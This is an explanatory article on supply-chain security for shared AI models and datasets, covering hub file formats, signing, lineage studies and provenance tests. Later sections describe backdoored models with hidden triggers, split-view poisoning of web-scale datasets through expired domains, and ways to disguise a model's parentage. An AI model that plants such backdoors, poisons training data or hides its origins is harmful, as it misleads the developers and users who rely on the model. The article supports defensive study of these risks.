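# Openly shared AI models and datasets as a supply-chain security problem

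## How models and datasets are shared, and what can be checked

A machine-learning model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. Few organisations have the data, hardware and expertise to train a large model from scratch. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, point out that adapting a finished model costs far less, so people who could never train their own can adapt one instead. They usually download the finished model from a hub, a public site such as Hugging Face or ModelScope where anyone can upload and download models and datasets. Hugging Face alone held about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems*.

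A product's supply chain is the people and organisations whose work goes into it. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something that the victim takes from a supplier and trusts.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, whether or not the maker publishes the training data and code. An open-source model comes with its weights, its code and enough information about its training data for others to study and rebuild it. People often call almost any downloadable model "open source", but the difference matters for security because only a release that meets the stricter definition gives outsiders something to compare the finished weights against.

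### From the laboratory to the product

Suppose a laboratory releases a language model by uploading its weights with a model card, the publisher's description of the model's training, uses and limits. A volunteer downloads the weights and fine-tunes them (trains them a little further) on a dataset that other volunteers collected. The volunteer then uploads the result from a personal account, either as a full set of weights or as an adapter, a small file of extra numbers used with the original weights.

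A third person then quantises the volunteer's model, storing each weight in about four bits instead of sixteen so that it can run on a laptop. Liu and Tsai (2026) observe in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this person usually has no connection to the model's maker. The hub hosts all these versions. Finally, a company downloads the quantised file, adds its own instructions and documents, and sells the result as a customer-support assistant.

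The company's customers see one product, but six parties have handled it or its ingredients: the laboratory, the people who collected the dataset, the fine-tuner, the quantiser, the hub and the company. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists similar parties and argues that each needs its own way to vouch for its contribution, because the deployed model combines all the contributions.

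Making a new version of a shared model takes very little work. An example in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* loads a third party's quantised copy of TinyLlama, a small chat model, and expands it to full precision. After making any changes, the user saves the model and converts it back with one script. No step in the example records what the user changed or links the new file to the old one.

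Decentralisation here means that many independent parties train, alter, package and host models. The term describes who does the work more than where the files are stored. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls Hugging Face the central distributor, so one company's rules and security affect most of the chain.

### What a download contains

A model on a hub is usually a folder of files, and the weights take up nearly all the space. The folder also contains a tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model processes, and a configuration file, which gives the number and size of the model's layers. Chat models also come with a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Each of these files affects what the model does. For example, someone who alters the template can change the model's input on every turn without changing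 the weights.

Some folders also contain custom loading code, Python files that run on the user's machine. Siddiq and colleagues explain that a configuration file could completely describe early neural networks, which used standard layers, but a model that represents word order in a new way, for example, needs code to apply its weights. Without that code, every user would have to rebuild the design by hand. The researchers' example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, which users load by setting an option to trust the repository's code. That code then runs with the same privileges as any other Python program the user starts. A hub that banned such files would lose many new designs.

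Some datasets contain the data itself, while others are an index, a list of web addresses from which each user downloads the images or documents. An index can stay identical byte for byte while the owner of a listed address changes the content at that address. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) note in *Sentry* that this owner may be an attacker who bought an expired domain name.

Three file formats hold most shared weights. The oldest in common use is pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. When Python opens a pickle file, it rebuilds the saved objects by following instructions inside the file. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* documentation, these instructions can import a module, call built-in functions that execute any text as code, or run code as they create an object. A malicious pickle can therefore take over a machine before the model answers any queries. Hubs scan for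 such files, with mixed success.

Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to prevent weights files from running code when they are loaded. A safetensors file has a header that lists the contents, followed by raw numbers, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* page states that loading one cannot run arbitrary code. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside security audit in 2023 found no critical flaw leading to code execution, though it did find imprecisions in the specification. The format has since spread widely. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), the foundation's technology chief for AI, Matt White, calls it a de facto standard for distributing open-weight models. The guarantee covers only loading the weights file, not Python files in the same folder or anything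 the weights have learned to do.

GGUF is the usual format for quantised models on personal machines. It is designed to hold everything needed to run a model in one file, including the weights, the tokenizer and any chat template. Its specification also defines optional fields for the person who quantised the model, the datasets used to create it and its parent models. Whoever makes the file supplies these values, and the format has no means of checking them. The entry for a parent model has room for a name, an author, a version and a web address, but no field for a hash of the parent's weights, so a program cannot use the entry to confirm that the named parent is the real one.

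### Four questions about a downloaded model

A user may want to know whether a file has changed since its publisher released it, who that publisher is, what the publisher made it from, and whether it behaves as the publisher describes. People often use "trusted" to cover all four questions, but each requires different evidence from different parties, and a file can pass one check and fail another.

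A user can check whether a downloaded file is unchanged by computing its hash and comparing it with the one the publisher posted. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and changing one byte of the file changes the string. Gan and Ghodsi note that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash or an input that produces a given hash. The comparison is useless if the file and the posted hash came from the same compromised page, since an attacker who can replace one can replace the other. A mismatch also doesn't show how serious a change is, because correcting a typo in the configuration and maliciously rewriting the weights both produce a different string.

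A signature ties the hash to a signer. The publisher uses a private key, which is a secret number, to compute the signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that hash. The user still has to learn whose key it is, and newer schemes help by linking the signature to an account that the signer logs into. Hashing and signing take little time for most models. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the 30-gigabyte repository of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in about 1.5 seconds. The largest model they tried, Llama-3.1-405B at nearly 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes.

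In the chain above, though, the laboratory's signature covers only its own files. Once the volunteer fine-tunes the weights, the hash changes and that signature no longer applies. The volunteer can sign the new version and the quantiser can sign the next one, so the company learns the name of the last person to handle the file. Liu and Tsai stress that this name proves little. A dishonest quantiser can validly sign a sabotaged file, and no signature connects the quantised file to the weights it supposedly came from.

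It is harder to establish what a model was made from, because the information is split among several parties. The laboratory knows its training data, the volunteer knows which model and dataset were used for fine-tuning, and the quantiser knows the source file and the settings. The hub records only what uploaders enter. Meiklejohn and colleagues write that users must take model cards "at face value", since nothing stops a publisher from lying on one. Honest publishers also leave gaps. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* cites earlier research that found developers often leave a model's dependencies implicit and track them poorly.

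Cryptography might eventually close part of this gap. Researchers have designed protocols for proving that a given model was trained on a given dataset. Some require the trainer to give the verifier the whole dataset, which companies that consider their data secret will not do. Others use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the verifier without revealing the data, but Meiklejohn and colleagues reported in 2025 that no such system had scaled to large models without prohibitive overhead.

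Anyone who has a model's weights can test its behaviour, but no one in the supply chain, including the laboratory, can give a complete account of it. Ordinary tests miss a backdoor almost by definition, because a backdoored model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) describes a street-sign classifier that researchers built to read stop signs as speed limits only when a particular sticker was on the sign. A buyer who tested it on photographs without the sticker would have seen good results. Hashes and signatures do not help with this problem. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's cyber-security agency, warns that they confirm a match with the source but do not reveal changes made before publication.

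Users reach a closed model only through its maker's service, so they can check less than they could with an openly shared model, but they have a known company to hold to account. Customers have no file to hash, so they cannot confirm that the model is the same one they used last week, except by testing its replies. They can test its behaviour but cannot examine its weights, and only the maker knows what it was made from. They can, however, write the maker's duties into a contract. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that an outside AI provider brings its own supply chain, and that shared responsibilities can be ambiguous enough to leave gaps.

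### The comparison with software packages

Software developers faced a version of this problem earlier. Modern programs contain hundreds of packages that strangers wrote and published on registries, and according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, model hubs increasingly resemble those registries. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare training code to source code, training data to a dependency (an outside component that a program needs), the training run to the build, and the finished model to the packaged program.

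If that were entirely true, model users could use the strongest check available for software, the reproducible build. A build is reproducible when independent people can compile the same source code and get the same program, byte for byte. They can confirm the match by comparing hashes, so they don't have to trust the publisher's machine. Liu and Tsai report that in continuous tests more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian are reproducible. This took about a decade of engineering, much of it spent on removing incidental differences such as timestamps and folder names.

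The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that AI developers publish a model's components and build instructions so that users can assemble the model themselves, much as they would reproduce a program from its source. Reproducing a program is valuable because reviewers can read the source and question suspicious lines, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. The training data is readable in principle, but there is too much of it for a person to go through, and a harmful effect may come from examples that look harmless individually.

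Models also differ from software packages in that outsiders seldom rebuild them. Compiling a package takes little computing power, while training a large model can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks. The training data and code for an open-weight model may not be public either. Even when everything is published, two training runs can differ slightly in their arithmetic and produce different weights, so there is no single correct hash to compare against.

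The comparison with software holds best for quantisation. It starts from a known file, takes little computation and follows a set procedure, so a third party could plausibly repeat it. Liu and Tsai find that even this takes care, because small differences between machines change the stored weights, and these changes can't be stripped out as a timestamp could.

### Early warnings

The missing checks have been known about since at least 2017. In 2019, Siva Kumar and colleagues, from Microsoft and Harvard, included supply-chain attacks among eleven kinds of deliberate machine-learning failure. Their example was the public collection of models for Caffe, an image-recognition framework popular at the time. Citing research from 2017, they reported that one model's hash did not match the one its authors had posted, and that 22 models had no hash. They read the mismatch as a sign of tampering, but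 an author could equally have replaced the file and forgotten to update the page. Without a signed record, nobody could tell which had happened.

In the same paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues asked whether a repository fails in its duty of care if it does not check the models it hosts, and whether a developer who unknowingly builds on a tampered model is liable to customers for the damage. They left both questions open.

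*S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) records a September 2024 meeting of software-security practitioners, where one participant called it an open problem to verify that a downloaded model came from its claimed author and that nobody had tampered with it. In April 2025 an industry group released a tool for signing models, which Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025).

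Meiklejohn and colleagues published their position paper the same year. They argue that the risks are serious, that attackers already exploit some of them, and that publishers should sign their models and commit cryptographically to their training data. They also present the opposing case that other problems with open models may be more urgent, that the tools change too fast to standardise on, and that any workable fix may add too much overhead. Their timings answer the overhead objection well. They reply to the objection about changing tools that hubs could adopt signing before the underlying software settles, which seems right but depends on the hubs wanting to. They had also built the signing library they recommend, which is a reason to be slightly cautious about their sense of urgency.

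The timings cannot show whether anyone would check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that the chip-maker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but enforcement on the receiving side is still manual.

### Two views of openness

Informed people still disagree about whether openness makes the supply chain safer. One view is that it does, because many people can inspect what they download. Researchers can scan files, compare copies, probe the weights for odd behaviour and repeat a conversion without asking permission, and a warning from any of them protects everyone. The volunteers who rebuild Debian's packages show that a scattered community can do such work for years. A closed service doesn't allow these checks, so a flaw its maker misses or conceals may stay hidden.

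The opposing view is that openness divides responsibility among so many parties that nobody takes it. Siddiq and colleagues describe how this can happen with loading code. Users trust the hub and its default settings, especially when a model has many downloads. The hub's maintainers trust contributors to publish safely, while contributors rely on the hub to isolate and verify their uploads. Each party has a reason to think that another does the checking, even though none is being especially careless.

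Both views could be true, since one concerns what people can check and the other what they do check, but they lead to different expectations. If inspection works, outsiders should catch tampered files quickly, and the most popular models should have the best records of where they came from because the most people examine them. If nobody takes responsibility for checking, even heavily downloaded models will lack such records, people won't check signatures, and malicious files will stay up until somebody finds them by chance.

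## Who publishes, who builds on whom, and tests of claimed descent

Researchers need download counts to check how well documented the most popular models are, but Hugging Face publishes counts for only the past 30 days. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the company's internal logs, which go back to June 2020. Four of the nine researchers work at Hugging Face.

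The team left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. This cut the number of models from 1.88 million to 851,000 but kept 97.6% of all downloads, about 2.2 billion. The hub's metadata often omits a model's parentage or training data, so the team hired four annotators to look these up for 2,875 models that had each ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. These models account for about half of all downloads.

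Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a small Meta model during its software tests, though few people use that model. The researchers therefore counted at most one download per user per day and, for most trends, ignored downloads of models more than a year old. The logs cover only models that were still public when the team collected the data, so they omit any malicious models the hub had already removed.

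### Whose models people download

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of downloads. Their share fell after hobbyists began adapting Stable Diffusion, an image generator released that year, and Chinese companies later attracted more downloads with strong language models. Chinese organisations accounted for 17.1% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and American ones for 15.8%. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models made up most of the Chinese share. Individuals with no declared affiliation accounted for 33.8%, and online or international groups for 23.8%.

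China's narrow lead depends on the counting method. Longpre and colleagues assigned countries only to organisations, to protect privacy, so a hobbyist in Ohio or Shenzhen counts as unaffiliated. These shares also credit each download to whoever uploaded the file. A download of a converted copy of Meta's Llama from lmstudio-community, a group that prepares models for personal computers, therefore counts towards an online group and not towards the United States. The decline of Google, Meta and OpenAI is a firmer finding, because it also appears when downloads are credited to the maker of the original model.

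Groups that mainly convert other people's models have become a large part of the supply chain. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads.

The annotators also recorded whether each popular model started from another model's weights. Over the whole period, around two-fifths of downloads in their sample went to such derived models: 21% to fine-tuned models, 16% to models trained further on large amounts of general data, and 4% to quantised copies. About 7% of downloads went to models altered at least twice. Quantisation is growing fastest, and models that used it rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025.

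Disclosure of training data fell over the same years. Up to 2022, 79.3% of downloads in the sample went to models whose makers had named their training data and made it available. That share fell to 53.5% in 2024 and just under 40% in 2025, when models with undisclosed data had more downloads for the first time. The share of downloads going to models with no stated licence rose from 17.3% to 31.2%.

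Part of the fall in disclosure may come from the labelling rules. For a derived model, the annotators considered only the data added at that step. If an uploader quantised a fully documented model and mentioned no further data, the copy counted as "not disclosed", even though quantisation may need no training data. More such copies would therefore lower the disclosure figure even if laboratories published as much as before. Still, many of the hub's most popular models lack the records an outsider would need to check their origins.

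### How traits change down a family tree

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped who builds on whom across 1.86 million Hugging Face models. Uploaders can tag a model with its parent's name and mark it as a fine-tune, a quantised copy, an adapter or a merge, which combines the weights of several models. They built family trees by linking models to their declared parents.

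IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants when the researchers collected their data. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantised copies came directly from IBM's model. Only two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own, but these extended the tree to five generations. A few trees on the hub have nearly 40 generations.

The researchers compared licences across 320,065 parent–child links and found that the child's licence differed from the parent's in 15% of them. Most changes were from restrictive terms to permissive ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the same agreement. When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such conditions. Some other changes were from a licence that bans commercial use to one that allows it.

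Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. However, they counted changes in licence labels, which don't prove a breach because a publisher can have permission to offer different terms. A company that reads only the last model's licence could still miss conditions imposed by the maker of an earlier model.

A derived model's card is also about half as long as its parent's, roughly 5,000 characters shorter on average. About 30% of derived models have a card with wording such as "automatically generated", which suggests that a software tool wrote at least part of it. A short card can be adequate if it points to a thorough one for the parent, but then the reader depends on the link being correct.

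Models adapted from the same parent resembled each other more in their metadata than they resembled the parent. People who adapt the same model tend to change its description in the same ways, whereas small, random changes should have left each child closest to the parent. Similar descriptions are therefore weak evidence that one model came from another.

### Models that scanners have flagged

When someone finds a fault in a shared model, its family tree can show who else may be affected. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, three researchers at Adelaide University took 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They searched for the models' names in public GitHub code, software packages, the family trees and Spaces, Hugging Face's hosted web applications.

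| Where people still used flagged models | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 136 | 419 models |
| Hosted applications | 657 | 1,239 applications |

One small text sentiment classifier appeared in all four places. It had more than 655,000 downloads, and references to it appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 hosted applications. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 new models. Only four of the 24 had moved to safetensors, while the others kept the file type that had led to the warning.

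"Flagged" means that an automatic scanner found something it classes as a threat, such as code that could run when the file loads, a structural change that could alter the model's output on a trigger, or an unsafe operation that could run while the model is in use. It does not mean that a person confirmed an attack or that the publisher intended one. The flagged model with the most descendants is YOLO11, an image-recognition model from the company Ultralytics, and the one mentioned most often in code is a test file from Hugging Face itself. A mention in code does not prove that a program ever loads the model. An unflagged model may still be harmful, since these scanners do not look for poisoned training data.

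To better gauge the actual risk, the researchers examined how some of the code loads flagged models. They found 554 places where the flagged problem could apply, and the code left 553 of them exposed. In 272 cases the programmer had used a loading function that offers no protection against malicious pickle files. In another 261 the programmer had omitted or switched off an available protection, and in 48 places the code explicitly allowed custom loading code to run.

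They also looked for code that routinely checked where models came from. In 1,156 Python files, they replaced the name of each flagged model with the same placeholder, then converted each file into a graph of how data moves through the program. They used software to find the most common patterns around the placeholder. After removing duplicates, they had 195 patterns, none of which verified a hash or the model's provenance. Many contained an "if" statement, but it only chose which model to load or checked whether a copy was already on the disk.

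The search kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each software library, so it would have missed a check that only a few projects make. A company might also vet its models before they reach the code. The finding is still good evidence that developers do not routinely verify models when they load them, and it fits the pessimistic view that everyone leaves the checking to someone else.

### Declared parents and disputed ones

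The family trees and the count of 419 descendants both rely on what uploaders declared. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, note that the parent field is optional and that Hugging Face does not verify it. They cite earlier research finding that more than 60% of the hub's models have no declared parent. Some of those models were not built from another model, but others have a parent that the uploader left out, and nobody can warn their users when a fault is found in the parent.

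Commercial products can have the same gap. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this after an outside developer identified the base model. A congressional report later discussed the case. Using Kimi was not in itself suspicious, because Moonshot published the weights for others to build on. But a customer who wanted to avoid models from a particular country, or to check whether a known flaw in Kimi affected the product, would have needed to know the base model from the start.

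In an earlier case, Reflection-70B, outsiders could examine the weights. Its promoters presented it in September 2024 as a breakthrough fine-tune. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, volunteers compared its weights with those of other models and found the claims did not hold up. In June 2024, outsiders had shown that another project, Llama3-V, was largely a copy of a different team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Each investigation depended on someone with the right skills deciding to spend time on it.

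### Testing descent from a model's answers

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a "black-box" test of model descent, which uses only a model's answers, not its weights. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a fine-tuned model should keep giving many of the same answers as its parent, including on subjects unrelated to the fine-tuning.

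To test whether model G is a fine-tuned version of model F, an investigator first needs unfinished sentences that different models are likely to continue differently. "To be or not to" is useless because almost any model will continue it with "be". The researchers had five language models write openings of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile".

The investigator sends the same openings to F and G, records the first token (a word or piece of a word) that each returns, and calculates how often they match. A high rate does not by itself establish descent, since unrelated models also agree fairly often. In one of the researchers' collections, pairs of pre-trained models gave the same token about a third of the time on average, and the medium and large versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 matched 64% of the time.

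For that reason the investigator also tests several controls, models that do similar work but are not ancestors of G. In a hypothetical test, G matches F on 520 of 1,000 openings and matches the closest control on 430. If G were no closer to F than to that control, a gap of 90 or more would occur by chance about three times in 100,000. If the control had matched on 500, a gap of 20 or more would occur by chance nearly one time in five, and the investigator could not conclude anything.

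Ten controls mean ten such comparisons, and each adds to the risk of a misleading result by chance. The test corrects for this with the standard Holm–Bonferroni method, which sorts the ten probabilities from smallest to largest. The smallest must be no more than 0.05 divided by ten, the next no more than 0.05 divided by nine, and so on until the largest, which must be no more than 0.05. The test identifies F as the parent only if all ten pass. This keeps the overall risk of a misleading result from a lucky set of openings to 5% or less.

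The correction cannot help when two independent models really are alike, perhaps because their makers trained them on the same medical texts. Asking more questions then only makes the resemblance clearer. In the experiments, longer tests identified more of the true parents but also produced more false matches.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on two collections of Hugging Face models, one with ten well-known pre-trained models and 100 fine-tuned descendants, and the other with 57 smaller pre-trained models and 383 known parent–child pairs. The main experiments did not specify a suspected parent, so the test picked the candidate that agreed most with G and checked whether its agreement was clearly higher than that of every other candidate.

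With 3,000 openings per model, 90–95% of the parents the test named were correct (its precision), and it found the parent of 80–90% of derived models (its recall). When the investigator started with one suspected parent, precision came close to 100%. The researchers later cut the number of openings to 500, with little loss of accuracy, by choosing ones on which the known models disagreed.

The results depend heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, precision dropped to 55% in the collection of well-known models and below 10% in the more varied one. If all the controls are general chatbots, one coding model will seem suspiciously close to another. An investigator can avoid this by choosing controls from the same field, but someone who wants a particular verdict could deliberately choose bad ones.

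The researchers also had no independent record of which models descended from which. They relied on uploaders' declarations and, for the larger collection, sometimes on models' names, descriptions and similar weights. Some of the test's apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the lineages it was checked against.

### Testing descent from the weights

When the weights are public, an investigator can compare them directly. Two models that different teams train from scratch have unrelated weights even if they share a design, whereas fine-tuning leaves most of the parent's weights nearly unchanged. Bin Adil and Aamir, two independent developers, built their tool, modelDNA, on this difference.

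Their software does not need the whole model. For a model with seven billion weights, it reads 100–300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes. It chooses where to read from each layer's position, function and size, so it samples the same places in any two models of the same shape. It then makes four comparisons:

- how widely the weights spread around their average in each layer;
- the short lists of numbers that rescale signals between layers;
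- the sampled weights themselves, position by position;
- the singular values of some layers, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions.

A public dispute in July 2025 centred on a comparison of the spread from layer to layer. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model derived from Qwen. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that people argued about the figure for days until someone compared it with the correlations for unrelated models, which ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Their tool prints this range next to every score.

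The tool combines the four comparisons into an estimated probability and names a parent only if it is 0.90 or above. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports that the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive. If it cannot make one of the comparisons, it uses the average value for unrelated models, so a missing result does not count as evidence of descent.

The developers tested the tool on models whose makers had documented their parentage. It recognised all 13 true parent–child pairs and made no false match among 107 pairs of unrelated models. The lowest score for a true pair was 0.94 and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66. The scores separated the two groups clearly, but the test was small and the developers were evaluating their own tool. They have published the data so that others can repeat the test.

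The method also works on many quantised files, which is useful because these often lack a record of how they were made. In the direct comparison of weights, a four-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. But at four bits and below, rounding changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does, so the tool can identify the parent but may not be able to detect whether the copy was also trained further.

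Bin Adil and Aamir went on to recover the recipes of merged models. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents' parameters. Suppose one parameter is 2.00 in the shared base model, 2.10 in fine-tune A and 2.00 in fine-tune B. If it is 2.06 in the merged model, A contributed 60% of the mixture, because the merged value differs from the base by 0.06 and A's differs by 0.10. A parameter that only B changed would give B's share in the same way.

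Real models differ at almost every position, so the tool finds the proportions that best fit about 500,000 samples of each type of layer. It solves

$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \beta_i (x_i - x_0)$$

where $y$ stands for the merged model's sampled weights, $x_0$ for the base's, $x_i$ for those of each possible parent and $\beta_i$ for that parent's share. Subtracting the base is essential. The parents' full sets of weights are almost identical, so many different mixtures would fit them about equally well. Their changes from the base usually point in different directions, which lets the calculation tell them apart.

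Monarch-7B's maker had published the proportions in which its three parent models were merged as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated them as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labelled the result ambiguous, because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added a lot of noise. In another merge, the proportions varied by layer, and the tool's estimates closely followed the published curves.

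The user has to supply the list of possible parents, and an incomplete list gives misleading shares. When the developers listed one model's grandparents but left out its actual parent, the calculation gave one grandparent a share of 0.44. The tool correctly did not classify the model as a merge, but a user who looked only at the shares could have mistaken them for the proportions in which models had been merged to make it.

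### False accusations

A test that does well on a benchmark can still lead to false accusations against many publishers when someone uses it to search a whole hub. Benchmarks often contain similar numbers of related and unrelated pairs, but almost all pairs of models on a hub are unrelated. Suppose a test finds 90% of related pairs and wrongly matches 1% of unrelated ones. If one pair in 1,000 is related, the test will produce about 11 false matches for every correct one.

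| | Balanced benchmark | Search of a hub |
|---|---|---|
| Related pairs | 100 | 100 |
| Unrelated pairs | 100 | 9,900 |
| Correct matches | 90 | 90 |
| False matches | 1 | 99 |
| Share of matches that are correct | 99% | 48% |

The test performs equally well in both columns, but more than half of the matches it reports in the search are false. For nine out of ten reported matches to be correct, the test could wrongly match only about one unrelated pair in a thousand.

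A benchmark of 107 unrelated pairs is too small to establish such a low rate. If a test makes no errors in 107 independent tries, its true error rate could plausibly be almost 3%. At that rate, the search in the table would produce about 280 false matches alongside the 90 correct ones. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and modelDNA's reference list has 37 base models, which makes more than 100 million possible pairs. An error rate of one in 10,000 would produce more than 10,000 false matches across those pairs.

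In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran several existing provenance tests on a target model and a growing pool of candidate parents. The tests judged each candidate separately, so each added candidate created another chance of a false match. Accuracy fell most clearly when the pool contained no true parent and the correct answer was to name none of the candidates.

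Their own method tests the whole pool of candidates together. It checks whether the closest candidate stands out from the rest by more than chance would explain. If so, it records that candidate as a possible ancestor, removes it from the pool and repeats the test, stopping when none stands out. It can therefore identify several ancestors, such as a parent and a grandparent. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, it found both 96% of the time and selected 2.1 models on average.

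According to Qiu and colleagues' proof, their method should include every true ancestor at least 95% of the time, given enough prompts. This guarantee offers less protection to someone facing an accusation, because the calculation assumes that all unrelated candidates are equally similar to the target, when some resemble it more than others. The researchers saw more mistakes in larger candidate pools for models with one true ancestor or none, and they suggest that models from the same family as the true parent sometimes caused them.

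They describe such tests as a first screening before experts look more closely, which seems the right use. A match is much more convincing if there was already a reason to suspect that particular parent, or if a different kind of test gives the same result.

### Distillation, retraining and disguise

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the answers of an existing one, the teacher. The student learns to behave like the teacher but need not contain any of its weights. Bin Adil and Aamir say that comparing weights therefore cannot detect the link. A test based on answers might reveal a resemblance, but it could not easily show whether the student's developer had copied the weights, trained on the teacher's answers or used similar data. A student can inherit its teacher's faults, so an undetected link matters for security as well as for credit.

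Heavy retraining weakens both kinds of evidence, because the model's answers and weights drift away from the parent's. It also costs more, and if the cost approaches that of training from scratch, a developer has little reason to start from someone else's model. Changing the model's shape can weaken the evidence at a lower cost. SOLAR-10.7B's developers expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and modelDNA could no longer line up the two sets of weights, so it reported no match and the difference in the number of layers.

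Someone who wants to hide a model's parent can also disguise the weights without changing the model's answers, for example by reordering a layer's internal units and then reordering the next layer's connections to fit. This moves the weights from their original places, which defeats three of modelDNA's four comparisons. Simple reordering does not change the singular values, so the developers treat a match there, with poor matches elsewhere, as a warning sign. They do not claim to catch someone willing to retrain the model to hide its origin, and they cite published attacks that defeated fingerprints once thought robust.

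Reordering would not fool the test by Nikolić and colleagues, which uses only a model's answers. But a company that offers its model only as a service could alter some answers before they reach the customer. The researchers assumed that the model's maker did not know how the test worked and was not trying to evade it, and left deliberate evasion to future work. Their accuracy figures therefore apply to publishers who forgot or did not bother to name a parent, and a publisher determined to hide one would be harder to catch.

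## Tampering with shared datasets: experiments and audits

A model with a correctly declared parent can still have a fault that came from its training data. The developer may not know about it, because most developers rely partly on shared datasets, whose contents can change, by accident or on purpose, at several points before training starts.

Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that models trained on it misbehave. It differs from an attack on the computer that opens a dataset, such as the 2026 breach of Hugging Face through a malicious dataset. A poisoned dataset can open normally and contain nothing a virus scanner would detect.

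### How people assemble shared datasets

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images that would take up several hundred terabytes. A maintainer could detect that an image has changed only by downloading it again and comparing it with a saved copy or hash. A user who never had the original has nothing to compare the new download with.

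Other datasets are snapshots, complete copies of a site at a particular time. Wikipedia publishes one twice a month, and Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly publishes copies of a large part of the web. Wikipedia's volunteer editors can spot and reverse a malicious edit, but any snapshot made in the meantime keeps it permanently. Nobody checks the web pages in Common Crawl for malicious edits in this way.

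Developers also merge datasets or select parts of them. LAION-Aesthetics consists almost entirely of images from an index called LAION-2B-en, so a changed image in the larger index can end up in the smaller one. Whoever compiles the new dataset could check each item only if the source's maintainer published something to check it against.

Some developers use a model to write their training text. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca, a popular collection of 52,000 instructions and answers. Readers can check whether the answers are correct, but only the person who ran the model knows what prompts it received.

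### Changed images behind an unchanged index

Researchers studying data poisoning long assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider with little money or skill could alter it.

In an attack called split-view poisoning, a dataset's maintainer and its user get different content from the same web address. Expired domain names make this easy, because anyone can register a name after its owner stops paying for it.

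The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022 and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. They then calculated how many images an attacker could control for $1,000 by buying the domains with the most images per dollar. The last column below is each dataset's size multiplied by their percentage for it, which is a minimum.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | Share on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
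|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | about 190 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | about 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | about 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | about 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | about 232,000 |

Older datasets tend to have a larger share of their images on expired domains, but newer ones are so big that even a small share contains many images. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 41,000 images. Even a new dataset can be vulnerable, because domains can expire while it is being collected. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

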